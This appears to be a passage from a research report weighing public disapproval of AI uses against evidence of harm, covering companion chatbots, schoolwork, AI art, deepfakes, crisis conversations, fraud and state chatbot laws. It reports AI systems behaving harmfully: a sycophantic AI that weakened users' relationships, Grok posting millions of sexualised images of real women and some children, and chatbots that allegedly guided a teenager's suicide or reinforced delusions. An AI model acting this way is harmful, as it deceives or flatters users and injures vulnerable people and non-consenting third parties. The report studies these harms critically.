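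This is the most direct evidence that chatbots displace human contact, but the effect is small and could result from the study's design. Participants knew which group they were in, and the abstainers earned an $80 bonus for complying, while the others earned less than $6. In the one-day group, 26% dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the abstainers. The study also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users. Two weeks after the trial ended, the abstainers were still less lonely, but by then almost 30% of the original participants were missing.

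Chatbots may also affect relationships through flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found that after three weeks with an AI that habitually agreed with them, people were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. They had also become nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family. Given a choice of response styles, most people preferred the flattering one because it made them feel understood, so people's choices are a poor guide to which chatbot is good for them.

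### A year with a companion

Experiments rarely last longer than a month, so evidence on longer use comes from following people who chose to use chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively, used them more for companionship or shared more personal things with them also spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The association was small. Using chatbots one standard deviation more intensively at the start was associated, through continued use, with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later.

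The researchers interpret this as a sign that chatbots replace time with other people, but the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so it can't show which changed first. Someone who becomes depressed may stop seeing friends and then turn to an app. The loss of 63% of the sample is also a problem, although most of those people dropped out because they left the recruitment website, not because of their companions.

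*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports repeated surveys of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year, which made it possible to examine whether changes in chatbot use came before or after changes in loneliness. The results depended on the measure of loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use of chatbots for company later felt lonelier. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

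Isolated people may be the most at risk, though Dunn thinks they might also benefit most. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), users with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. The Guangzhou findings may differ because the studies covered different ages, countries or kinds of chatbot, and neither study can show that chatbots caused the outcomes it found.

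Companion chatbots do their users close to no harm on average over a few weeks, and may do slight harm over a year. Heavy users fare worse in most of the studies, but it is unclear how much of that the chatbots cause. Most of the measured harm falls on users. Zhang and colleagues argue that friends and relatives also lose company when someone turns to a chatbot instead, which is plausible, but they did not survey either group.

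### The deaths of young Character.AI users

A rare catastrophe would barely affect averages like these. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that several families have sued Character.AI, alleging that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) describe such claims against chatbot companies as unadjudicated and say that they cannot represent the population or establish a cause.

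One family's case ended in a mediated settlement, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026), so no court decided whether the app contributed to the death. Companies sometimes settle even weak claims to avoid a trial.

Character Technologies, the company behind the app, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, but the bankruptcy is no evidence that the app killed anyone. The company said that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had contributed to its shortage of cash (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). This blames the lawsuits in part without conceding that they are justified. The business was also struggling to make money (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026).

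Two days after the filing, a large group of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any buyer would have to deal with unresolved safety and privacy issues. They alleged that the company had marketed the app as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that their document is neither a lawsuit nor a formal objection to a sale. The states would still have to prove these claims too.

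Counting deaths cannot show whether companion apps raise the risk of suicide either. Roughly one in 10,000 older American teenagers dies by suicide each year, so about 100 of every million users that age would die by suicide in a year even if an app had no effect. To show that a companion app raises the risk, researchers would need to compare its users with similar teenagers who do not use it, in a study large enough to detect a small change in a low rate. If an app caused ten extra deaths per million users, a study of a few thousand people would almost certainly miss the increase.

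A court could still reach a finding about a single death by examining what the chatbot wrote to a child in their last days, whether the company knew of the danger, and what it did about it. If the families are right, the harm is extremely severe and falls on a few children and those who love them. An average change in loneliness of a few hundredths of a standard deviation provides almost no evidence about that harm.

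### Schoolwork after the AI is gone

Students who hand in a chatbot's work usually get good marks for it, so the assignment cannot show whether they learned anything. Experimenters therefore let students practise with AI and then test them without it.

The most influential of these experiments took place in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), some classes practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot built on GPT-4, while others practised without AI. Students with the chatbot did 48% better during practice, but in the exam that followed, which they took without it, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. For example, if students who practised without AI averaged 60 out of 100, those who practised with the chatbot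 would have averaged about 50.

The team also tested a version with safeguards to protect learning, which largely avoided the harm. This is the clearest evidence that an AI tutor and an AI that does the work have different effects, because the same experiment compared both. However, students who practised with the safer version did not clearly do better than those who practised alone.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a similar result from a shorter experiment. In it, 585 people worked on fraction problems with or without AI help, then all attempted three problems without it. Those who had used AI solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the others, or about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. They also gave up on problems slightly more often, but that difference was not statistically significant. The difference in correct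 answers is small, but it appeared after a single session.

Another randomized trial, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), found that students who studied a topic with access to AI did better on a test than those who studied without it. Students without AI improved from 30.6% to 56.3% correct, and those with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher. The gains were still there a week later. Students with AI access were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which might have inflated their scores that day. This is less likely to explain the gains a week later, unless they broke the rules again.

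| Study | What people did with AI | Score without AI, relative to people who never had it |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Practised maths with an unrestricted chatbot | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | Practised maths with a chatbot that had learning safeguards | Little or no loss |
| *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* | Solved fraction problems with AI help | 8% lower |
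| *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* | Studied a topic with AI access | 13% higher |

The pattern fits the idea that people learn less when AI supplies answers they would otherwise have worked out, and can learn more when it explains something they are trying to understand. But the studies also differ in subject, length and participants' ages, so the table can't prove this explanation.

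Evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with the pessimistic results. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of records from a commercial learning platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch. It compares problems that are easy to hand to a chatbot with those that are not, and supervised work with unsupervised work. The spread of AI reduced the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained from them. Nobody assigned students to use AI, so this conclusion assumes that nothing else affected the two kinds of problem differently over the period. But the students were doing their real homework, so they had no reason to act like participants in an experiment.

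Using AI to do a task does not necessarily make people worse at it. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), adults did a work-style task with or without an AI assistant, then answered questions about it unaided. Those who had used AI did no worse, and the less educated among them did modestly better. But the questions came immediately and covered the same task, so the results do not show whether anyone learned a lasting skill.

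None of these trials tested handing in an essay that a chatbot wrote, which is the use people condemn most. A student who does this skips the practice altogether, so if the essay would have taught her something, she probably loses at least as much as the Turkish students did. Some students told Kim and colleagues that their assignments were busywork. If they were right about a particular assignment, they lost little by skipping it.

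The loss from doing schoolwork with AI is likely to be fairly widespread, because it appeared in ordinary classes, not just among struggling students. Students may also fail to notice it. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI in the Turkish trial were too optimistic about how much they were learning. Most of the harm falls on the student who uses the AI, but some falls on honest classmates who compete for the same grades, and on employers who rely on those grades and may hire someone who cannot do the work.

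### What happens to artists' earnings

The economic case against AI art is that it takes money from the people whose work made it possible. *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* (2022), written when image generators were new, argues that money that would have gone to artists now goes to the owners of the software. Companies had trained that software on artists' pictures without permission and were charging the public to use it. Midjourney, for example, charged $30 a month for unlimited images. The argument could hold even if every customer was happy with the pictures, since the harm falls on artists who had no part in the sale.

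An early study, *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023), found that established artists earned more, not less, after generative AI arrived in a market for commissioned art. It used a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions without researchers arranging it. These artists received 116% more orders and earned 65% more revenue. The study found no sign that newcomers using AI had taken their share of the market, and it advised artists to embrace the technology.

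If orders rose by 116% and revenue by 65%, the average order brought in about a quarter less than before. Artists were earning more by completing more than twice as many orders. Some may have used AI to work that fast, but an illustrator who refuses to use it would earn less if prices fell and they worked no faster.

The study's explanation for the growth also no longer holds. It suggested that artists kept their customers because image generators could not yet make small changes on request, so a client who wanted a different hat on a character still needed a human. People now edit pictures by asking a chatbot. A study of the earlier software is therefore a poor guide to whether clients will still hire illustrators, and the effect on artists' earnings could well have reversed.

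AI-made tracks get between 1% and 3% of plays on Deezer, which limits how much streaming income they can have taken from human musicians so far. If the service divided a fixed sum according to plays and paid for every play, human musicians would lose at most about 3% of that sum. This estimate leaves out work that never reaches a streaming service, such as a jingle that a shop owner once commissioned and now generates. The loss may also be uneven, and a musician who lives on background music could lose a much larger share than 3%.

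Customers who commission a picture are often paying for the artist's labour and skill, and *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) describes how hard it has become for them to tell whether that is what they received. Buyers may pay a human artist's prices for AI-generated pictures, while artists who have never used AI may face accusations they struggle to disprove and lose commissions as a result. The paper studies how online art communities settle these disputes, which involves protecting both customers from deception and artists from unfounded accusations.

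## Do the most condemned uses cause the most harm?

People's ratings of AI uses reflect more than the harm they expect. In Eriksson and colleagues' model of personal uses, perceived unnaturalness lowers a use's acceptability more than perceived risk does. For a voice-or-text romance, perceived unnaturalness alone lowers the predicted rating by about 1.4 points on the 7-point scale, although trials find that AI companions do their users little harm on average. The raters also judged one person's use, and had no reason to consider how many other people do the same thing.

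### Harm per user and total harm

Harm per user is how likely and how severe the harm is for one user. Total harm is the sum of the harm to all users and the people they affect.

Suppose that in a country of 100 million adults, 2 million use AI in a way that most people condemn, and it harms 5 in every 1,000 of them, or 10,000 people. Another use, which hardly anyone minds, has 50 million users and harms 1 in every 1,000 of them, or 50,000 people. The condemned use is five times as dangerous for each user, so someone who warns a friend against it is right. But the accepted use harms five times as many people, and cutting its risk by one-fifth would spare as many people as ending the condemned use.

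In the example, all harms are equally bad. If the condemned use led to suicide attempts and the accepted one to wasted afternoons, the condemned use would do far more harm in total. The example also holds the condemned use at 2%, when disapproval may be the reason so few people do it. If the stigma faded and use rose to 10%, the two totals would be equal, so a low total can be a sign that disapproval is keeping use down.

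Both uses in the example harm only the people who choose them, but when a tool harms other people, a single user can have dozens of victims.

### Images of people who never used the tool

"Nudify" tools turn an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. YouGov's polling on permitted uses showed nearly universal condemnation of them. Thorn (2025), a charity against child sexual abuse, found that 84% of young people think such images do harm. In a Common Sense Media survey of 1,314 American teenagers, 82% of those who had seen AI-generated sexual content said that making it without the subject's permission should be illegal. But 23% thought it less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt".

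Few people make sexual deepfakes of other adults without permission. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of 7,231 adults led by Google researcher Rebecca Umbach. In the survey, 2.6% of Americans, 3.5% of Australians and 6.1% of Britons admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share such images. Across the three countries, 18% had deliberately looked at sexual deepfakes.

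In the invented country, 2.6% of adults would be 2.6 million people. If each had a different victim, they would have harmed 52 times as many people as the accepted use did. Some respondents probably ticked boxes carelessly, which inflates estimates of rare behaviour. Even if nine in ten admissions were false, there would be 260,000 victims.

Some of these users intend harm. In Umbach's survey, 26% of those who shared images and 22% of those who made them said they wanted to destroy the person's reputation, although the most common reason for sharing was to have fun or make a joke. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from ISD, a think tank that studies online abuse, examined requests for deepfakes and the discussions around them and found that control and power over women mattered more than sexual gratification. Survey respondents may be more willing to say they were joking than to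 admit such motives.

Estimates of how many young people have been victims of explicit deepfakes vary widely. PBS's *How AI is being used to create explicit deepfake images* reports that, in a Thorn survey of about 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, one in 17 had been targeted and one in eight knew someone who had been. Common Sense Media's figures imply that about 5% of all teenagers have seen AI-generated sexual content of themselves. But Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one-third of teens* describes a George Mason University survey of 557 teenagers in which more than a third said someone had made such images of them.

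The highest figure is hard to reconcile with Thorn's. If a third of teenagers were victims, far more than one in eight would know one, unless most victims kept it secret. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025), a survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, found that 31% of victims had told nobody, but it covered every kind of abuse involving intimate images, most of which does not need AI.

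A few users can hurt many people. In 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey used an app to make fake nudes of more than 30 female classmates, who had to keep attending lessons with the boys. Common Sense Media lists anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts among the effects that victims of such images report.

The largest known outbreak began in late December 2025 on Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. Users asked Grok to put real people into bikinis and sexual poses, and it posted the results publicly. The New York Times (2026) estimated that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 1.8 million of them sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them of children. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's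 AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center used software to classify a sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the results, so the figure for children is based on about 100 pictures.

The Center counted pictures of people in swimwear and underwear as well as more explicit ones, and neither team could check whether the people pictured had consented. The totals also do not show how many people made the requests or how many women the pictures depicted. A few thousand users asking for hundreds of images each could have produced 1.8 million.

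Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, reports that governments around the world protested within days. X restricted the feature on January 14, but the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the platform. A mainstream chatbot had made the images easy to get, while public opinion had not become more tolerant in December. This suggests that inconvenience had limited their number at least as much as shame had.

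### Crises in ordinary chatbots

Far fewer people object to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, but people in crisis use them too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people are in more than one group. ChatGPT then had over 800 million weekly users, so Platformer put the numbers at about 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million. A companion app with 10 million weekly users would have as many people showing signs of strong attachment only if they made up 12% of its users.

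These estimates count people in distress, whether ChatGPT caused the distress, relieved it or made no difference. They also include false alarms, which OpenAI says it must tolerate to catch rare conversations. If its software wrongly flagged 4 ordinary users in 10,000, more than half of the 0.07% would be mistakes.

How much harm ChatGPT does in these conversations depends on how often it responds badly. OpenAI estimated that an update in October 2025 reduced the rate of unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it did not publish the rate itself. On a set of deliberately difficult test conversations, the new model met the company's standard 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the old one. Typical conversations are easier, but if 1% of the 1.2 million people received a reply that made things worse, that would still be 12,000 people a week, more than the total harmed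 by the condemned use in the invented country. OpenAI has since added "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT notice danger signs that emerge gradually.

The best-known individual case is Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to the Australian Psychological Society's summary, they alleged that ChatGPT guided him to take his own life.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups 11 later cases in which chatbots were linked, mostly by allegation, to self-harm, delusions, violence or material unsuitable for children. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI, added them between May and July 2026. In one, a web developer in Montreal died by suicide after conversations in which OpenAI allegedly failed to intervene. In another, ChatGPT allegedly reinforced a Californian man's delusions before he attempted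 suicide. In a third, a school stabbing in Finland injured three pupils, and the attacker had reportedly planned it with ChatGPT's help.

At least eight of the 11 cases involve ChatGPT, and at most two involve a companion app. ChatGPT has many more users, though, so these counts are not evidence that it is more dangerous per user. Among the companion users in Rainie and Husser's survey, ten times as many had used ChatGPT as Character.AI. People who disapprove of companion apps may be right about the risk to each user but overlook most of the people in crisis.

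### Health advice

Many Americans ask chatbots about their health, although most told YouGov they would not allow AI tools to give medical information. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports a June poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, in which 29% of Americans said they use AI for health information or advice at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024. Only 56% of these users were confident they could tell true health information from false, so about 13% of all adults seek health advice from AI at least monthly without that confidence.

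A wrong answer does harm only if the person acts on it and ends up worse off than they would have been otherwise. The polls do not measure either condition. The alternative to AI matters a great deal for people who can't afford a doctor. In a focus group quoted in Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), an uninsured woman in North Carolina said AI tells her whether she should see a doctor. Her other option is to call her mother, who tells her to look it up online.

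In the invented country, 29 million people would use AI for health advice every month. If the advice seriously harmed one in 1,000 of them over a year, 29,000 people would be harmed, nearly three times the total for the condemned use. But if it also led one in 500 to see a doctor in time to prevent something serious, it would help 58,000. Without knowing both rates, nobody can tell whether health advice belongs near the top of a ranking by harm or does more good than harm. Many raters in Eriksson and colleagues' study called relying on such advice risky, which is a prediction of harm that researchers could test.

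General worry about AI is even less useful for identifying harmful uses, because it is so widespread. In Navigator Research's December 2025 survey, 70% of Americans were concerned about the growing use of AI and 77% used it themselves, so at least 47% were both concerned about its growing use and users themselves.

### Fraud with accepted tools

Much of what fraudsters do with AI consists of tasks that people accept in other settings. Hardly anyone minds using AI to draft an office email, and a criminal can draft a fake message from a bank in the same way. Atherton's list includes an allegation by Google that a group used its chatbot Gemini to build websites for text-message scams. Surveys will find that people approve of using AI to write emails or build websites but almost unanimously disapprove of using it to steal, because they object to stealing.

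The best figures on losses come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports of online crime from the public. In 2025, it received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land. These made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. For comparison, reported losses from all romance and confidence scams were $929 million.

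The true figure could be much higher, since scam victims often can't tell whether software wrote the messages. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI said its figures might be too low. If AI played a part in a quarter of all reported losses, those losses would total $5.2 billion.

The $893 million could also overstate the harm AI causes. About $632 million of it came from investment scams, and some of those use "AI" only as a sales pitch for a fake trading scheme. Many other scams would have gone ahead without AI, perhaps with fewer victims. Fraud that relies on AI still does at least hundreds of millions of dollars of damage a year in the United States, but how much of that damage AI adds is unknown. Like nudified pictures, this fraud mostly harms people who never chose to use the tool.

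### What incident counts leave out

Incident databases seem to offer a way to compare such different harms. Atherton sorted the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026 into ten groups. The table shows three of these groups, and one harm outside the ten, alongside other evidence of their scale.

| Kind of harm | New incidents, May–July 2026 | Other evidence of scale |
|---|---|---|
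| Scams and impersonation | 27 | $893 million in reported US losses in 2025 |
| Sexual images and related abuse | 12 | One in 17 young people targeted, in Thorn's survey |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, delusions or violence | 11 | 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week with signs of suicidal planning, an unknown share of them harmed by it |
| Students learning less | No such group | Exam scores 17% lower in the Turkish trial |

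The number of people involved varies widely between incidents. One entry in the AI Incident Database covers a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-cloning software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least $28 million. Another covers a Texas student who reportedly posted one fake nude of a classmate. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a separate monitor, in which *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) is a single entry covering about 3 million images. According to another OECD entry, New York authorities in September shut down 12 deepfake pornography sites with about 1,200 victims.

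Atherton warns that the number of incidents in a group does not show how often that harm occurs. For example, after noticing reports of AI-made videos around an election in Kosovo, he searched for earlier ones. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents come from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, and they make up more than half of the political manipulation group.

Journalists' choices affect the counts even more, because the database relies on news reports. An essay published by the AI Incident Database lists reader interest among the things that may shape press coverage of AI incidents. Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) reports that recorded incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that those involving malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022. Atherton told Booth that the overall rise partly reflects closer media attention. The OECD's *Trends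 in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* found that attention moves between subjects, with some receiving a shrinking share of coverage over time.

If reporters prefer stories that alarm their readers, the database will make the alarm look justified. Suppose newspapers in the invented country report 1 in 100 of the harms from the condemned use and 1 in 1,000 of the harms from the accepted one. The database would then contain 100 incidents for the condemned use and 50 for the accepted one. A reader would conclude that the condemned use does twice as much harm as the accepted one, when it does a fifth as much.

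Factors other than alarm also distort incident counts. Atherton's groups include 19 incidents of fabricated quotations and similar errors in legal filings, journalism and official documents. A lawyer's invented citation alarms few readers, but it enters the public record when a judge punishes it. Shame lowers the counts, because some victims of image abuse tell nobody. Some harms never produce an incident, such as a student learning slightly less algebra or a musician gradually losing commissions. Simon Mylius, a researcher who classifies the database's incidents, told Booth that gradual harms of this kind "add up to quite significant harms overall".

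### How well the two rankings match

The table compares the strength of disapproval with the evidence on harm and leaves out benefits. The judgements in the last column are rough because the harms are measured in different units, and there is no agreed way to weigh a lost exam mark against a suicide attempt.

| Use | Disapproval | Harm per user | Total harm | Does disapproval match harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
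| Sexual images without consent | Nearly universal | Very high, and falls on others | Large | Yes |
| Romance with an AI | Very strong | Slight on average, possibly severe for a few | Probably small, as few people do it | Probably too strong on average; unknown for rare deaths |
| Handing in AI-written schoolwork | Strong | Moderate loss of learning | Probably large | Roughly |
| Health advice | Moderate | Unknown | Unknown | Data too thin |
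| AI-made pictures and songs | Mixed | Little for the user, uncertain for artists | Unknown | Data too thin |
| Everyday use of general-purpose chatbots | Weak | Very low on average | Possibly large | Probably too weak |
| Writing, voice and web tools that fraudsters also use | Weak for the tools, universal for the fraud | Very low for ordinary users, very high per fraudster | Large | Only when people judge the purpose |

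The rankings of condemnation and harm match best at the top. People are right to condemn nudified pictures most, whether harm is measured per user or in total, and they can see the harm without statistics because each picture has an obvious victim.

Below that, disapproval is a fairly poor guide to harm. People strongly disapprove of AI romance, though its average harm seems to be slight, and only weakly disapprove of ordinary chatbots, though these expose hundreds of millions of people to a tiny risk. Disapproval matches harm better for schoolwork, although people may object to AI-written essays because they are dishonest rather than because students learn less from them.

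New evidence, such as data on suicides among young users of AI companions or on artists' recent earnings, could substantially change the estimates in several rows. To measure harm from health advice, researchers would need to compare people who ask a chatbot with similar people who don't, and record which group ends up sicker. OpenAI could narrow the range of estimated harm for ordinary chatbots by publishing how often ChatGPT responds badly to people in crisis.

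## How does public disapproval reach laws and company rules?

State legislators in the United States introduced nearly 100 bills about chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), and 12 states had passed laws on AI companions by September. Many people object to AI companions, but the documents that lawmakers and their researchers wrote contain little evidence that these objections produced the laws. The documents rely mostly on deaths, lawsuits and usage figures, though politicians may well read opinion polls without citing them.

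### What people want from regulators

In July 2026, Katherine Ognyanova and colleagues surveyed 5,154 US adults. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% wanted strict regulation of AI because of its potential risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Support for strict regulation was similar in both parties, at 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans.

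Both options included a reason, so neither exactly matched the view of someone who wanted strict rules for a different reason, such as distrust of AI companies. The respondents came from an online panel, not a random sample. Of them, 72% had used a major AI tool, so at least 31% had both used AI and wanted it strictly regulated. People can want strict rules for AI without disapproving of their own use of it.

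The survey's more specific questions were about AI that judges people, not about AI companions, AI-written essays or AI art. About three-quarters of respondents wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when they use AI to evaluate workers, make decisions about customers or assess students, and fewer than 6% disagreed. Between 45% and 54% thought AI should play no part in decisions such as hiring, loans or parole.

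Americans also want lawmakers to rein in AI but trust neither party to do it, according to Navigator Research. In its July 2026 poll of competitive congressional districts, 65% viewed AI companies unfavourably and 23% favourably. People who dislike AI companies can support regulation without disapproving of what the companies' customers do.

Of the messages about AI tested in the same poll, those about harm to children and rising prices concerned people most. Campaigners can use such results to decide what to talk about. Public opinion could therefore influence which harms politicians emphasise, even if no bill or committee report mentions a poll.

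### What researchers tell lawmakers

The clearest case of a poll reaching lawmakers is the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions*, a briefing for members of Congress dated August 14, 2026. It cites Pew figures showing that one in ten adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and one in 25 use them for companionship. Those figures measure use, and the briefing cites no poll on whether people approve of AI companions. Eleven days later, Pew published its finding that more Americans think chatbots hurt lonely people than help them.

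The briefing could also mislead a hurried reader about use. Its section on companion chatbots cites the Pew figures as evidence that the public has begun using these products more often. But Pew asked about chatbots of every kind, and one survey cannot show an increase. A later footnote acknowledges that Pew did not report how much of the companionship came from general-purpose chatbots. The briefing does warn that using general-purpose chatbots for company raises similar issues.

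Before a hearing in November 2025, the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations (2025) gave its members a memo citing Pew's findings that 34% of adults had used ChatGPT and that about one in ten parents of children aged 5 to 12 said their child used chatbots. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission, described the policy problem in terms of emotional and relational harms.

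California's legislators heard mainly about individual tragedies when they considered SB 243, the state's first law on companion chatbots. Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) describes the suicides of a 14-year-old boy in Florida and a man in Belgium. It also describes a Texas teenager with autism who lost 20 pounds and withdrew from his family after a chatbot became his only confidant. The committee's analysts contrasted companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI with general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, but one of their examples of harm was a version of ChatGPT that reportedly endorsed a user's decision to stop taking psychiatric medication.

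The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), a bill that would ban AI companions for under-18s, opens with five findings. They cover the spread of chatbots among minors, the harms chatbots could cause and the government's interest in preventing those harms, but they don't mention public opinion.

Lawyers have a good reason to cite harm to children, such as a death, in a chatbot bill, even when its supporters are motivated by public disapproval. Chatbot laws may restrict speech, and a US law that restricts speech because of its content usually has to serve a compelling interest. Protecting children from harm can qualify, but majority disapproval does not. The last of the GUARD Act's findings uses the phrase "compelling governmental interest", and the California committee warned that a court had blocked parts of an earlier state law about social media on free-speech grounds.

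### Does "AI companion" include ChatGPT?

Suppose a 70-year-old widower and a 15-year-old girl each tell ChatGPT about their day every evening because they have nobody else to talk to. Neither has signed up for a product sold as a companion. Whether a law on AI companions protects them depends largely on whether it defines companions by their intended purpose or by what they can do.

New York's 2025 law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, defines the systems it covers by their purpose. It applies to systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is exempt, so the law probably doesn't protect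 the widower and the girl.

Where it applies, New York State's 2025 law, *N.Y. General Business § 1701*, requires a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Legislators enacted these rules as part of a large budget law, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The vote is therefore weak evidence of what legislators or their constituents thought of AI companions.

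The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, defines a companion chatbot by capability, as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across conversations. The law exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service and technical assistance, a description that does not fit ChatGPT. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls California's definition slightly broader than New York's.

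On this reading, SB 243's crisis protocol would cover the widower, and he would receive a notice that he was talking to AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. The girl would also get a reminder every three hours to take a break, but only if OpenAI knew she was a minor. A company could still cite the committee's analysis, which separates companion chatbots from ChatGPT, as evidence that legislators never meant the law to cover ChatGPT.

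California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, presumably after Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, conclude that the definition carried over from SB 243 is likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots. Companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Most of the new duties, including risk assessments, independent audits and switching off long-term memory by default, start in July 2027. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the state's new child-safety laws also limit chatbot sessions.

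Other states differ in the same way. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* that most of the 12 laws cover bots that have human-like features and sustain relationships. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", which includes ChatGPT. All 12 require companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to have a protocol for suicidal users. Connecticut also forbids offering a companion bot to minors if the bot could foreseeably engage in certain harmful interactions. Taken literally, that could keep the girl off almost any general-purpose chatbot, since few companies can guarantee that theirs will never do so.

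The GUARD Act originally defined companions as chatbots "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship or emotional interaction. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee reported in May 2026 covers chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction in certain ways, such as taking part in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". If a user tells ChatGPT that she is lonely, a sympathetic reply might be enough to make ChatGPT a companion under this definition. EFF, a digital rights group, considers the new definition narrower but unclear in borderline cases. The committee also limited the age checks to companions, while the original bill required them for all chatbots.

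### New York's second attempt

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a much broader law on October 28, 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system that holds a conversation with "ongoing, adaptive responses", and bars companies from providing 12 kinds of feature to minors. It exempts research and technical assistants only if they cannot respond on other topics, so it covers ChatGPT whether or not anyone uses it for companionship. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

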